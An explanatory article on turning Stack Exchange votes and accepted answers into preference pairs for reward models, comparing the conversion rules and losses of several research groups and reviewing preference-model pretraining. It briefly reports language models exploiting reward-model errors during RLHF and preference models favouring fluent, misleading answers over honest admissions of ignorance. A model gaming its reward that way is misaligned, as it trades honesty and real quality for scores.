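# Community votes and accepted answers on Q&amp;A sites as preference and instruction data

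## How votes and acceptance work, and what model training needs from them

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects ranging from mathematics to cooking. Its oldest and largest site, Stack Overflow, opened in 2008 and serves programmers. On every site, one person posts a question, other people write answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Votes and acceptance are meant to guide later visitors to a good answer. AI developers also use votes as evidence of which of two answers people prefer, and they use both votes and acceptance to choose answers that a language model should imitate.

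Both uses depend on what a vote or an acceptance means, which depends a good deal on who can vote or accept and what they give up by doing so.

### Votes and reputation

Each answer on a question page has an up arrow and a down arrow beside it, with a number between them. The number is the answer's net votes, its upvotes minus its downvotes. The site calls this the answer's score, which can be confused with the scores that models assign to answers. An answer with twelve upvotes and three downvotes shows a 9, and so does an answer with nine upvotes and no downvotes.

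An upvote has a loose meaning. Stack Overflow explained in a notice to newcomers who tried to vote too early that upvoting "indicates when questions and answers are useful". Readers cast the same upvote whether they have tested an answer or merely like the way it explains things.

Reputation is a user's point total on a site, and it determines who may vote. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, and acceptance earns 15. A downvote on an answer takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the person who cast it, according to Stack Overflow's help pages. According to the same pages, a user can gain at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits, but points from acceptance don't count toward this limit.

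Historically, a Stack Overflow user needed 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). The thresholds vary slightly across the Stack Exchange network. On Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network itself, downvoting requires 100 points. A user with 200 points on one site starts with a bonus of 100 on every other site they join, which is enough to upvote but, on most sites, not to downvote. Someone who earned 200 points answering cooking questions can therefore upvote physics answers on their first day on the physics site, with no record in physics.

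In October 2025 Stack Overflow opened voting to all its users by introducing "free votes", which change an answer's net votes but earn its author no reputation. In an earlier trial, each eligible user got up to five free votes a week. Users with fewer than 15 reputation points could use them to upvote or downvote, while those with 15 to 124, who could already upvote, could use them to downvote. Votes cast since October 2025 come from a somewhat wider group of users than those cast in the previous seventeen years.

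The rules make upvoting easier than downvoting. Downvoting has traditionally required eight times the reputation that upvoting does, and a user who downvotes an answer loses a point of reputation. The Stack Overflow blog post *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) offers an informed guess, consistent with these incentives, that downvotes were much rarer on Stack Overflow than on Reddit, where voters lose none. A score of zero probably means that nobody voted more often than it means that upvotes and downvotes cancelled out, and an absence of votes is weak evidence that an answer is bad.

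Few users with voting privileges vote, according to Stack Overflow, which gave this as its reason for testing prompts to vote in early 2025. The prompt raised the number of new monthly voters in the test group by 3.8%. Users who do vote are limited to 30 votes a day, plus 10 more for questions only. An answer's vote count therefore reflects the choices of a minority who decided for themselves which pages to read and which answers to vote for. Developers, by contrast, recruit raters to compare answers under instructions, and raters must judge every pair they are given.

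### Acceptance and the order of answers

Only the person who asked the question can accept an answer, and they can accept only one. The FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange describes it as the answer that solved the asker's problem or dealt with the question most thoroughly. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* gives a weaker definition, in which acceptance means that the answer worked for the asker personally, not necessarily that it is perfect or final. Some askers never return to accept an answer, so a missing mark may mean either that every answer failed or that the asker left. Others accept early and don't move the mark when a better answer arrives.

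For years Stack Overflow also put the accepted answer at the top of the page and ranked the rest by net votes. Users had asked the company to drop this since 2013, and in September 2021, after doing its own research, it began to rank all answers by net votes alone. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which signal deserves more trust. One argued that the asker is the one with a motive to try the solution, whereas other readers often upvote an answer that just looks convincing. Another replied in effect that the asker's mark is unreliable and matters little to anyone else. Several wanted acceptance to break ties as a compromise, because when an answer has only one or two votes, the asker's approval is a large share of the evidence.

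Other sites in the network kept the accepted answer at the top unless their communities asked for the change. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu asked for it, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling chose to keep the old order. A dataset drawn from the whole network therefore mixes votes from pages with different layouts, and its Stack Overflow votes come from both before and after the change. These differences matter because an answer's position on the page affects how many people read it.

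Stack Overflow now sorts answers by net votes by default, with the highest first, and labels this order "Highest score" in the menu. Readers can instead sort by date or by Trending, which Stack Overflow introduced to raise answers with recent votes on fast-changing subjects such as JavaScript. Stack Overflow chose the plain ranking deliberately. According to the 2009 post, a more statistical ordering from Reddit was a poor fit, partly because few questions draw more than 30 answers and partly because readers would be puzzled to see a lower number above a higher one.

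An accepted answer can have far fewer votes than another answer to the same question. Stack Overflow gives a Populist badge to users whose top-scoring answer has more than double the net votes of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. For example, an answer with a score of 23 would qualify if the accepted answer had 11. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 users who earned the badge in February 2026, and explained that such answers sometimes offer another approach and sometimes replace an outdated solution. In the same month, the site began allowing questions that ask for recommendations and experience, after years of closing them as opinion-based. The accepted answer to such a question can hardly be the one that solved the problem, so acceptance becomes closer to a statement of taste.

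### What the public data dump records

Stack Exchange periodically publishes its users' contributions as a data dump, with a separate set of files for each site. The posts file has one row for each question or answer. Each row holds the text, the posting date, the author's identifier and the net votes at the time of the dump. An answer's row also holds the identifier of its question, and a question's row holds the identifier of the accepted answer, if there is one. A developer can use these fields to gather all the answers to a question, rank them by votes and find the one the asker accepted.

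A second file lists each vote with its type and the day it was cast. It omits the voter's identity for ordinary upvotes and downvotes. Neither file records the voter's reason or the order in which the answers appeared on the screen at the time. The dump counts views per question, not per answer, so researchers cannot tell how many people read an answer without voting on it.

Deleted posts are missing too. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that they are also missing from the Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the same material in a web browser. The missing posts include some of the worst answers, which would have been the clearest examples of what to avoid.

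### Copying answers and comparing them

The two kinds of training that use this data need different things from it. Instruction tuning further trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the answer from the request, one fragment of text at a time. This training needs no bad answers, and votes or acceptance are used only to select which answers to include.

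A preference model, often called a reward model, learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, one labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The trained model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers it rates as better. To build one, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next fragment of text, with a layer that produces this number at the end of the answer.

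Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic compared the two approaches on the same data in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. One set of models learned to imitate the good example in each pair, and another set, the preference models, learned to score the good example above the bad one. The preference models were much better at picking out the superior text when quality came in degrees, as with summaries of articles. The two did about equally well when the answer was simply right or wrong, as with a Python function that either passes its tests or fails them. A developer training a model to imitate must either keep only the very best examples, and end up with few, or include weaker ones and teach the model to copy them. A preference model can also learn from the weaker examples, because it is trained to score them below better ones.

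Askell and colleagues give the popularity of a Stack Exchange answer as an example of quality that varies by degree, so votes are the kind of data where training on comparisons helps. However, their test measured only how well each model told better text from worse, and a model that judges well still has to be turned into one that writes well.

### The pairwise loss

Training a preference model means adjusting it, pair after pair, to reduce a number called the loss. Write r_chosen for the score that the model currently gives to the chosen answer and r_rejected for the score of the rejected one. The pairwise loss is

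log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

with the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, set out the connection. The model treats the gap between two scores as a statement about probability: the chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is 1 / (1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance.

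Suppose the model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, so the implied chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The loss is about 0.31 if the first answer is labelled as preferred and about 1.31 if the second is. Two equal scores imply a chance of 50% and a loss of about 0.69 with either label. The chance and the loss depend only on the gap and the label, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

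The same arithmetic determines the strength of the correction. Each pair pushes the two scores apart, in the direction of the label, with a force proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite result. In the example, the force is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it disagrees. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if a joke has outscored a careful answer, the mistaken pair pushes a good preference model's scores almost three times as hard as a correct pair with the same gap would. The formula also treats a pair labelled by a trained rater the same as one labelled by a handful of passing readers, so the developer's only protection is to choose the pairs carefully.

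Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished preference model to train a language model. The language model answers a large number of requests, the preference model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Scoring errors matter more at this stage because the language model can learn to exploit them. Wang and colleagues mention high scores for answers that are good only on the surface.

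### Why developers turned to votes

Good comparisons between answers are slow to collect because someone has to read both answers and understand the question well enough to judge them, and that person has to be paid. Askell and colleagues noted that high-quality data from people may be expensive, and their own results give reason to doubt that cheap labour solves the problem. They had contractors from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, make about 6,000 comparisons between language models of different sizes. The contractors' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but barely moved between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the brief instructions and the contractors' incentive to finish quickly.

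Forum votes cost the developer almost nothing by comparison. Users have already read the answers, often because they had the same problem, and their votes are public. Votes also provide much more data. Wang and colleagues assembled roughly 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone, while the three sets of human preferences they later used to refine their models held about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples.

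Most of that supply dates from the site's busier years. Cornelißen reports 207,169 new questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its peak month, and 969 in September 2026. In an October 2026 statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company still described its "human-validated content" as material for training and improving models.

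## Turning votes and acceptance into preference pairs

A few lines of code can convert the data dump's vote totals and acceptance marks into preference pairs, but the developer has to make choices that the voters never considered, such as whether an answer with 14 votes should be preferred to one with 12, or how many upvotes the asker's acceptance is worth. Developers have chosen differently, so the same two answers can get opposite labels.

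The usual procedure is to discard questions with fewer than two answers, score each remaining answer, and drop pairs of answers with equal scores. Training pairs are then sampled from the rest, often with a limit on the number of pairs per question.

### What drops out

The first step discards more than half of the questions, because most questions in the Stack Exchange data that Wang and colleagues collected had only one answer. These questions yield no preference pairs, however good the answer is or however many people voted for it. Questions with several answers typically have fewer than six.

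Ties remove more pairs. Most answers in the same data have fewer than ten votes and many have none, so two answers to one question will often have the same total. A question with two answers and no votes gives no pair unless the asker accepted one of them.

The questions that remain are probably not typical of the site. Each needed answers from at least two people and, in most cases, at least one vote, which favours common problems over obscure ones.

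Askell and colleagues took one pair from each question that could supply one, which gave them 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing.

### What acceptance is worth

Take a question with five answers, whose net votes are 47, 14, 12, 3 and −2. The asker accepted the answer with 12.

Askell and colleagues score an answer as

log2(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it

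and give −1 to any answer with a negative total. They write "upvotes", but a count of upvotes can't be negative, so they evidently mean net votes. For the answer with 47 votes, log2(48) is about 5.6, which rounds to 6. The answer with 14 gets 4. The answer with 12 would also get 4, but acceptance lifts it to 5. The last two get 2 and −1. The accepted answer thus ranks second, above one that readers preferred by two votes.

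Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which takes net votes and counts acceptance as one more upvote. The five scores are then 47, 14, 13, 3 and −2, so the answer with 14 votes ranks second and the accepted one third. A preference model trained on this pair would learn to prefer the answer with 14 votes, the opposite of what it would learn under the rule of Askell and colleagues.

The two rules give the asker's choice very different weight. Askell and colleagues add 1 to a base-2 logarithmic score for acceptance, which is roughly equivalent to doubling the answer's votes. An accepted answer with 12 votes therefore outranks any rival with up to 21, ties with rivals that have 22 to 44, and loses to those with 45 or more. Wang and colleagues count acceptance as one extra vote, so it can break a tie or turn a one-vote deficit into a tie, but it can't reverse the order of two answers.

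The two rules differ little on pages with very few votes. If two answers have no votes and the asker accepted one, both rules rank the accepted answer higher, and the label depends only on the asker's judgment. That is reasonable when there is little other evidence. The larger bonus is harder to defend when dozens of people have voted, since some of them may have found a fault that the asker missed.

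The five answers form ten pairs, so a developer who draws one pair at random will get our disputed pair one time in ten. But if the page had only the answers with 14 and 12 votes, the choice of rule would decide the label every time.

Rounding also affects small gaps somewhat unevenly. Totals from 11 to 21 all round to 4, so, acceptance aside, Askell and colleagues would discard a pair with 21 and 11 votes as a tie. They would keep a pair with 11 and 10, because 10 rounds to 3. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 each get a different score, so a single vote is enough to make a pair in the range where most answers lie. The rounding therefore removes little of the weak evidence from pages with few votes. Wang and colleagues don't round, and accept any difference as a preference.

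### How many pairs from one question

A question with n answers, all with different scores, can supply n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two answers make one pair, five make ten and fifty make 1,225. If a developer used every pair, the few questions with many answers would supply much of the training data.

Repetition is a second problem on pages with many answers. In our example, the answer with 47 votes appears in four of the ten pairs and wins each time, while the answer with −2 loses four times. A preference model could reduce its loss by memorising those two texts without learning what makes an answer good. Stanford researchers collected 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments for *Stanford Human Preferences* (2023), and the dataset's notes warn of this overfitting and suggest limiting the number of pairs per post.

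Taking one pair per question, as Askell and colleagues did, avoids both problems but discards most of the possible pairs when a question has many answers. *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, allows up to ten pairs per question. Our five answers make exactly ten pairs. A sixth answer would make fifteen, and five would have to be dropped. Even with this limit, a question with five answers can have ten times the influence of a question with two.

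In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) sampled questions rather than answer pairs at random, so a question with many answers came up no more often than any other. Each time they drew a question, they trained on all its pairs together.

### Using the size of the gap

Vote totals are usually discarded once they have been used to label the preferred answer. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to the company's training library, infers the preferred answer from the score and then passes the two texts to the pairwise loss. The loss therefore treats a lead of 47 to 3 the same as a lead of 14 to 12.

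One remedy is to discard pairs with close scores. For its Reddit data, Stanford suggests keeping pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other (the score is net votes plus one). In a test on cooking questions, a preference model trained only on such pairs, with at most five per post, was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5. The researchers changed the ratio and the cap together, so it's unclear which change helped. Wang and colleagues varied only the score gap on Stack Exchange and found that it made little difference.

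A ratio is a better measure than a difference because vote counts depend on traffic. If ten times as many people read a page, a lead of 4 votes to 2 might become 40 to 20. The difference would grow tenfold even though readers' opinions hadn't changed, while the ratio would still be 2.

Rosset and colleagues used the ratio in two places. They first selected questions with at least two answers, at least one of them with a positive total, and at least one pair in which the higher total exceeded the lower by 30%. This left 905,000 questions with an average of 3.4 answers each. Only one pair per question has to meet the 30% condition, so closer pairs from the same question are kept too. Our example passes because 47 is more than 30% above 14. A developer who applied the threshold to each pair would drop the pair with totals of 14 and 12, since 14 is only about 17% higher.

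For the pairs that remain, Rosset and colleagues replaced the usual pairwise loss with a margin loss:

max(0, m − (r_chosen − r_rejected))

Here m is the margin, the lead in score that the chosen answer has to reach. Once it has that lead, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone. The researchers tried several ways of setting the margin, and the best was

m = log10(votes for the chosen answer / votes for the rejected answer)

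The margin is about 1.19 for 47 votes against 3, but only 0.07 for 14 against 12, so the model has to score the answer with 14 votes only slightly higher. This is a gentler way to handle close pairs than discarding them, unless the model has the pair in the opposite order. The margin loss then applies its full gradient until the order changes, even if the two extra votes were an accident. The formula doesn't include acceptance, so the asker's approval can't help the answer with 12 votes.

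The formula also fails for some of the data. If the rejected answer has a vote total of zero, the formula divides by zero, and our answer with −2 votes gives a negative ratio, which has no real logarithm. Anyone applying the formula to Stack Exchange must either drop such answers and lose some useful bad examples, or change their totals first.

Rosset and colleagues also used votes to build other kinds of pairs. People who answer a question generally try to address it, so pairs from a single page contain few irrelevant answers. They therefore paired each question's own answers with answers to similar questions, choosing popular ones more often. A popular answer to the wrong question tends to be long, well formatted and confident, so the preference model can only reject it by checking whether it fits the question.

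They also had ChatGPT merge the two answers with the most votes, and labelled the result as better than any answer with fewer votes than both. On our page, ChatGPT would merge the answers with 47 and 14 votes, and the accepted answer would be among the rejected ones. They fixed the margin at 0.25 for pairs that included machine-written text, because these had no vote ratio. A human answer would get the same margin if it had about 78% more votes than its rival.

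### Votes as a probability

In *VPO* (vote-based preference optimization), Cho, Park and Lee (2024) kept pairs with close scores but weakened their labels. Their motivating example is a Reddit thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. The top comment, with a score of 101, explained how sugar balances the other ingredients in a cheesecake. Two others, with scores of 15 and 14, made almost the same point, that they use less sugar to taste the other flavours. Ordinary conversion turns this one-vote difference into a preference as firm as the top comment's lead over a comment with a score of 9.

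VPO replaces the firm label with a target probability. If the two answers have v1 and v2 votes, the target for the first is

p = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

where c is a positive number that the developer chooses. Cho and colleagues derive this from a standard Bayesian argument. Before seeing any votes, they suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, with a spread of possible probabilities around one half (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to c). They then treat each vote as one person's choice between the two answers, update the distribution, and take its average. The effect is the same as giving each answer c imaginary votes before counting. Larger values of c pull the target towards 50%.

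With c = 1, the value that worked best in their experiments, 14 votes against 12 gives a target of 15/28, or about 54%, and 47 against 3 gives 48/52, or about 92%. The table compares the four rules on our example and marks the accepted answer with an asterisk.

| Votes | Preferred by Askell and colleagues | Preferred by Wang and colleagues | Margin, Rosset and colleagues | Target, Cho and colleagues |
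|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 14 | 47 | 47 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 47 and 12* | 47 | 47 | 0.59 | 79% |
| 47 and 3 | 47 | 47 | 1.19 | 92% |
| 14 and 12* | 12* | 14 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 14 and 3 | 14 | 14 | 0.67 | 79% |
| 12* and 3 | 12* | 12* | 0.60 | 76% |
| 3 and −2 | 3 | 3 | undefined | 80% if −2 counts as 0 |

To train on a target probability p, a developer splits the pairwise loss into two terms, one with weight p that treats the first answer as the winner and one with weight 1 − p that treats the second as the winner. Suppose the model scores both answers equally, giving each a 50% chance of winning. With a firm label, the gradient on the score difference has a magnitude of 0.5. With the 54% target, the magnitude is about 0.04, and it falls to zero when the model's estimate reaches 54%. If the estimate rises above 54%, training lowers it. A vote-based target therefore limits how far apart the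 scores should be, whereas a margin only sets a minimum lead.

The score gap at which the push stops is the natural logarithm of (v1 + c)/(v2 + c). With c = 1, this is the difference between ln(1 + v1) and ln(1 + v2), which is Askell and colleagues' formula in another base, without the rounding and the acceptance bonus. Rosset and colleagues' margin is also a difference of logarithms, but without the added 1. All three rules share the assumption that each doubling of votes is about as informative as the one before. They differ mostly in how they handle small vote counts.

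The added votes matter most when vote counts are small. The ratio of 2 votes to 1 is the same as that of 200 to 100, but the first lead could easily be chance. With c = 1, VPO gives these pairs targets of 60% and 67%. This is still a weak safeguard for Stack Exchange, because one vote against none also gets 67%, the same target as a lead of a hundred votes. Raising c to 5 lowers the target for one vote against none to about 55% and leaves the target for 200 against 100 at about 66%. Cho and colleagues had less need for a larger c because they used Stanford's Reddit data, which excludes comments with a score below 2.

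That choice of data also avoided negative totals. If the other answer had −2 votes, the formula would give our answer with 3 votes a target of 4/3, which is not a probability. Counting −2 as 0 fixes the arithmetic but hides the difference between an answer that two people disliked and one that nobody voted on. The dump's vote file would show whether a −2 came from two downvotes or from a near-even split, but none of the four rules uses it.

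The Bayesian argument's weaker point is its assumption that each vote is a choice between two answers. On Stack Exchange, a reader can upvote both, or upvote one without having scrolled down to the other. The 76% target for 47 votes against 14 is therefore better treated as a rule for how strongly to train on the pair than as the share of readers who would choose the first answer after comparing the two.

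Cho and colleagues tested that rule with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers to 805 general requests with answers from the same models before this training. With LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the version trained on vote-based targets won 55% of the comparisons and the version trained on firm labels won 33%. A version that assumed every label had a 30% chance of being wrong won 52%, so most of the improvement didn't need the votes. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, firm labels won 56%, the 30% assumption won 50%, and vote-based targets won 57%, a gain over firm labels that is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The case for using votes is that they did at least as well as the better alternative on both models, and a developer can't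 easily know in advance which alternative will be better.

Giving more weight to large vote gaps also gives more weight to traits that correlate with them, such as length. In the Reddit data, comments that won by a wide margin were about 15% longer than those that won narrowly, and models trained with VPO wrote longer answers.

A wide vote margin does not guarantee a better answer. Cho and colleagues reproduce a thread in which someone asks why shower water feels different on the head and on the body. One reply, with a score of 21, says that nerves are unevenly distributed and tells the reader to search for "human homunculus". Another, with a score of 9, explains how hair absorbs heat and holds cooler water against the scalp. Cho and colleagues consider the more popular reply engaging but less clear. The pair would still pass Stanford's suggested filter because one score is more than twice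 the other, and VPO would give the more popular reply a target of 69%.

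## Preference-model pretraining on forum votes

Votes supply plenty of labels, but many are wrong. Askell and colleagues proposed using them early in training, so that better data could correct the errors later. A preference model trains first on millions of pairs from the web, a stage they called preference-model pretraining (PMP), and then on a much smaller set of comparisons that people made for the target task. If PMP taught the model some general features of good text, developers would need fewer of these expensive comparisons.

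### The three stages

The procedure starts with ordinary language models. Askell and colleagues used seven, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Each had been trained to predict text using 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books, with some Python code. A small part of this text came from Stack Exchange, so the models had already been trained on answers from the site, but not on comparisons between them.

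PMP followed, using data from three websites, including 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, labelled by the logarithmic vote score, and 1.1 million from Reddit. The two halves of a Reddit pair contain the same post and comment chain except for the last comment, and the half whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. The researchers kept only forums they considered high-quality. They left out one where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, because it overlapped with a test they planned to use.

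The other 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia and involve no votes. When editors undo suspected vandalism, they often note this in the page's history. The researchers took the affected section before and after such an edit and labelled the restored version as better. About 70% of the pairs in the mixture of all three sources came from Stack Exchange.

In the last stage, fine-tuning, each model trained on comparisons for one of seven tasks. For the first task, trained workers had compared two summaries of the same article. The second, HellaSwag, tests common sense by having the model choose the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five were ethics tests. Four of them require a verdict, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, and the fifth requires judging which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Askell and colleagues measured the gain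 from PMP as the difference in accuracy on unseen examples with and without it.

### What PMP gained

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the mixture clearly improved the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. Smaller models didn't appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. Askell and colleagues graph these gains but don't list figures for each model. In most tasks the advantage was clearest below about 10,000 pairs, though PMP often raised the final accuracy too.

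Some of the gain at 500 pairs may be a head start. The researchers fine-tuned in batches of 32 pairs, so one pass through 500 pairs gives the model only about 16 updates. A model without PMP must learn to produce a useful score in those updates, while a model with PMP has already had thousands of updates to learn this. But the small models had the same pretraining and gained nothing from it, so the large ones must have learned something more from the web data.

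Pretraining on Stack Exchange, Reddit or Wikipedia improved later fine-tuning on a variety of tasks. The Wikipedia labels come from editors removing vandalism, so what the models learned wasn't specific to votes. Stack Exchange is attractive mainly because it has so many pairs. The researchers also combined two preference models for summaries, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, hoping that they had learned different things. This improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

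How well a model predicted the web labels was also an imperfect guide to its later performance. On unseen pairs from the three websites, larger models generally had a lower loss, but the 52-billion-parameter model did worse than the trend predicted. Askell and colleagues didn't know why, but suggested too little data, poor training settings, or a limit set by randomness in the data as possible causes. No model can predict which answer wins by a vote or two through luck. Yet the largest model still benefited most from this pretraining when it moved on to other tasks.

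Fine-tuning also seems to correct the scale of the scores. When Askell and colleagues pretrained models on Stack Exchange and fine-tuned them on summaries, the probabilities implied by the scores matched the workers' choices well on the summary test for all but the smallest model.

### Good and bad labels in place of rankings

Askell and colleagues got better results by turning each ranked pair into two comparisons, each using only one of the answers. In the earlier example, the first comparison contains the 14-vote answer twice, once preceded by the word GOOD and once by the word BAD, and the GOOD version should score higher. The second contains the 3-vote answer twice, with the same two words, and the BAD version should score higher. This doubles the mixture from 8.3 million pairs to 16.6 million.

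Training on relabelled pairs instead of ranked pairs also changes what the score measures, from the quality of an answer to how well a label fits it. Relabelled pairs never require the model to score one good answer above another.

The labels still depend on which answers happened to be paired. The answer with 14 votes is labelled good when paired with the one that has 3, but bad when paired with the one that has 47. Because each question supplied only one pair, each answer received a single label that depended partly on chance. A model can average out this chance variation over millions of questions, but relabelling doesn't remove it.

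Relabelling raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though results varied considerably between tasks. This surprised some of the researchers, who might have expected a ranking to help here too because preference models had beaten imitation most clearly on ranked data.

The choice of tasks may have contributed to the result. Four of the seven require a verdict such as acceptable or unacceptable, which is closer to choosing between GOOD and BAD than to ranking answers. An average over all seven could therefore favour relabelled data even if ranked data worked equally well for comparing an assistant's replies.

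### The unscrambling explanation

Askell and colleagues think that rankings transfer less well than good and bad labels because the model has to unlearn the rankings. Suppose a model learns from votes to score a short working fix above a patient explanation, but the people who made the fine-tuning comparisons prefer the explanation. Fine-tuning then has to reverse that order and many others like it, which the researchers describe as unscrambling the model's existing ratings. A model trained on good and bad labels has a less rigid order to undo.

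They tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could control how much two rankings disagreed. They took all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and put them in a random order. The "text" for each combination was simply the same two letters repeated several times. Every model was eventually fine-tuned on this order, but the models began with different training:

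- Four trained on copies of the order that the researchers had scrambled with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps.
- One trained on labels that called the top half of the correct order good and the bottom half bad.
- One had no pretraining on the symbols.

Ten swaps can move at most 20 of the 676 symbols, while 640 swaps typically leave only about 15% of them untouched.

The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more fine-tuning pairs a model needed to learn the correct one. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, a model did worse than one with no pretraining. The good and bad labels worked about as well as the order with 40 swaps, which was worse than a nearly correct ranking but better than a badly wrong one.

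The experiment supports the claim that a wrong ranking can do harm, but it is weaker evidence for relabelling because the researchers took the good and bad labels from the correct order. On real data, those labels come from votes, as does the ranking that may be wrong. A closer test would have split each scrambled order into a good half and a bad half, then compared those labels with the scrambled order. The improvement on the seven real tasks is a better reason to relabel, and unscrambling plausibly explains it.

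### Adding a language-modelling loss

The pairwise loss transferred poorly by itself. Askell and colleagues added a second term, which trains the model to predict the better text, as in ordinary language-model training:

total loss = λ × (pairwise loss) + μ × (language-modelling loss on the better text)

The weights λ and μ set the importance of each term. The researchers pretrained models on Reddit pairs with different weights, then fine-tuned them on summaries and HellaSwag. They always used both terms during fine-tuning, so only the pretraining differed. Other combinations of data gave similar results.

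| Pretraining loss | λ | μ | Accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with no PMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling only | 0 | 1 | About the same |
| Pairwise only | 1 | 0 | Better with few pairs, worse with more |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently better |

The first row is a control that makes it unlikely that PMP works merely by giving the model more forum text to train on. The second row seems to show an early advantage that later becomes a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that a model trained only on comparisons relies on trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words occur, which don't help with other tasks. Training it to predict the text as well would force it to use features that matter to language.

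They didn't check which features the models had used, but length is a plausible guess. A model can measure it easily, and it was correlated with wide vote margins in Cho and colleagues' Reddit data.

The two design choices also interact. In a relabelled pair, the winning text may be a poor answer with BAD in front of it. If the researchers applied the language-modelling loss to the relabelled pairs unchanged, the model also learned to predict poor answers, though with a label marking them as poor.

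Other researchers have reused the combined loss. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), a study of reward models for customised preferences, adds an imitation term for the better response to its ranking loss.

Askell and colleagues also made a smaller change, which helped with and without PMP. They put a special marker at the end of every text and had the model produce its score there. A few closing words can reverse the meaning of a passage, and without the marker the input doesn't show whether the text has ended.

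### Human answers against machine answers

Askell and colleagues also tried a variant that used votes only to choose the better text. They trained a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the preferred comments in their Reddit pairs, then replaced each rejected comment with text from that model. The preference model therefore learned to score human writing above machine writing. Developers can make such pairs from almost any collection of good human text, even without votes.

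This version transferred much better than the original Reddit pairs to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, but the results on the ethics tests were mixed. The researchers suspected that it had an advantage on tests containing machine-written text. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag are machine-written, so a model that had only learned to recognise machine writing would do well there. Many of the summaries were also machine-written, but none of the text in the ethics tests was.

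That limits the variant's usefulness for RLHF, where a language model writes every answer the preference model scores. Recognising machine writing doesn't help the preference model choose between two machine-written answers, although it might push the language model towards a more human style.

### PMP in a complete assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made PMP part of Anthropic's procedure for training an assistant. They used the same model sizes and the same three websites. For fine-tuning, they recruited people to chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn, which produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

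Together these make more than 30 times the 5,000 comparisons at which Askell and colleagues had already seen the gain from PMP shrink, so PMP may have contributed little to the final preference models. Bai and colleagues applied PMP to all their preference models, so they had none without it to test this. They found that accuracy kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so more human judgments were still useful after pretraining on web data.

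On about 200 comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference models chose the better response 86% of the time. Another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. But the models were confidently wrong in three cases, each time preferring a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. The models strongly favoured a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors over a response that admitted to not knowing.

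Bai and colleagues suggested that people had written the misleading answer, whereas the preference models had trained only on machine-written replies. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but PMP included millions of human-written texts. Either fine-tuning weakened what the models learned from those texts, or they never learned to catch this kind of error. Votes could even have encouraged the error, since an answer that says only "I don't know" is unlikely to win many upvotes on Stack Exchange. Testing preference models with and without PMP on such cases would help show which explanation is right.

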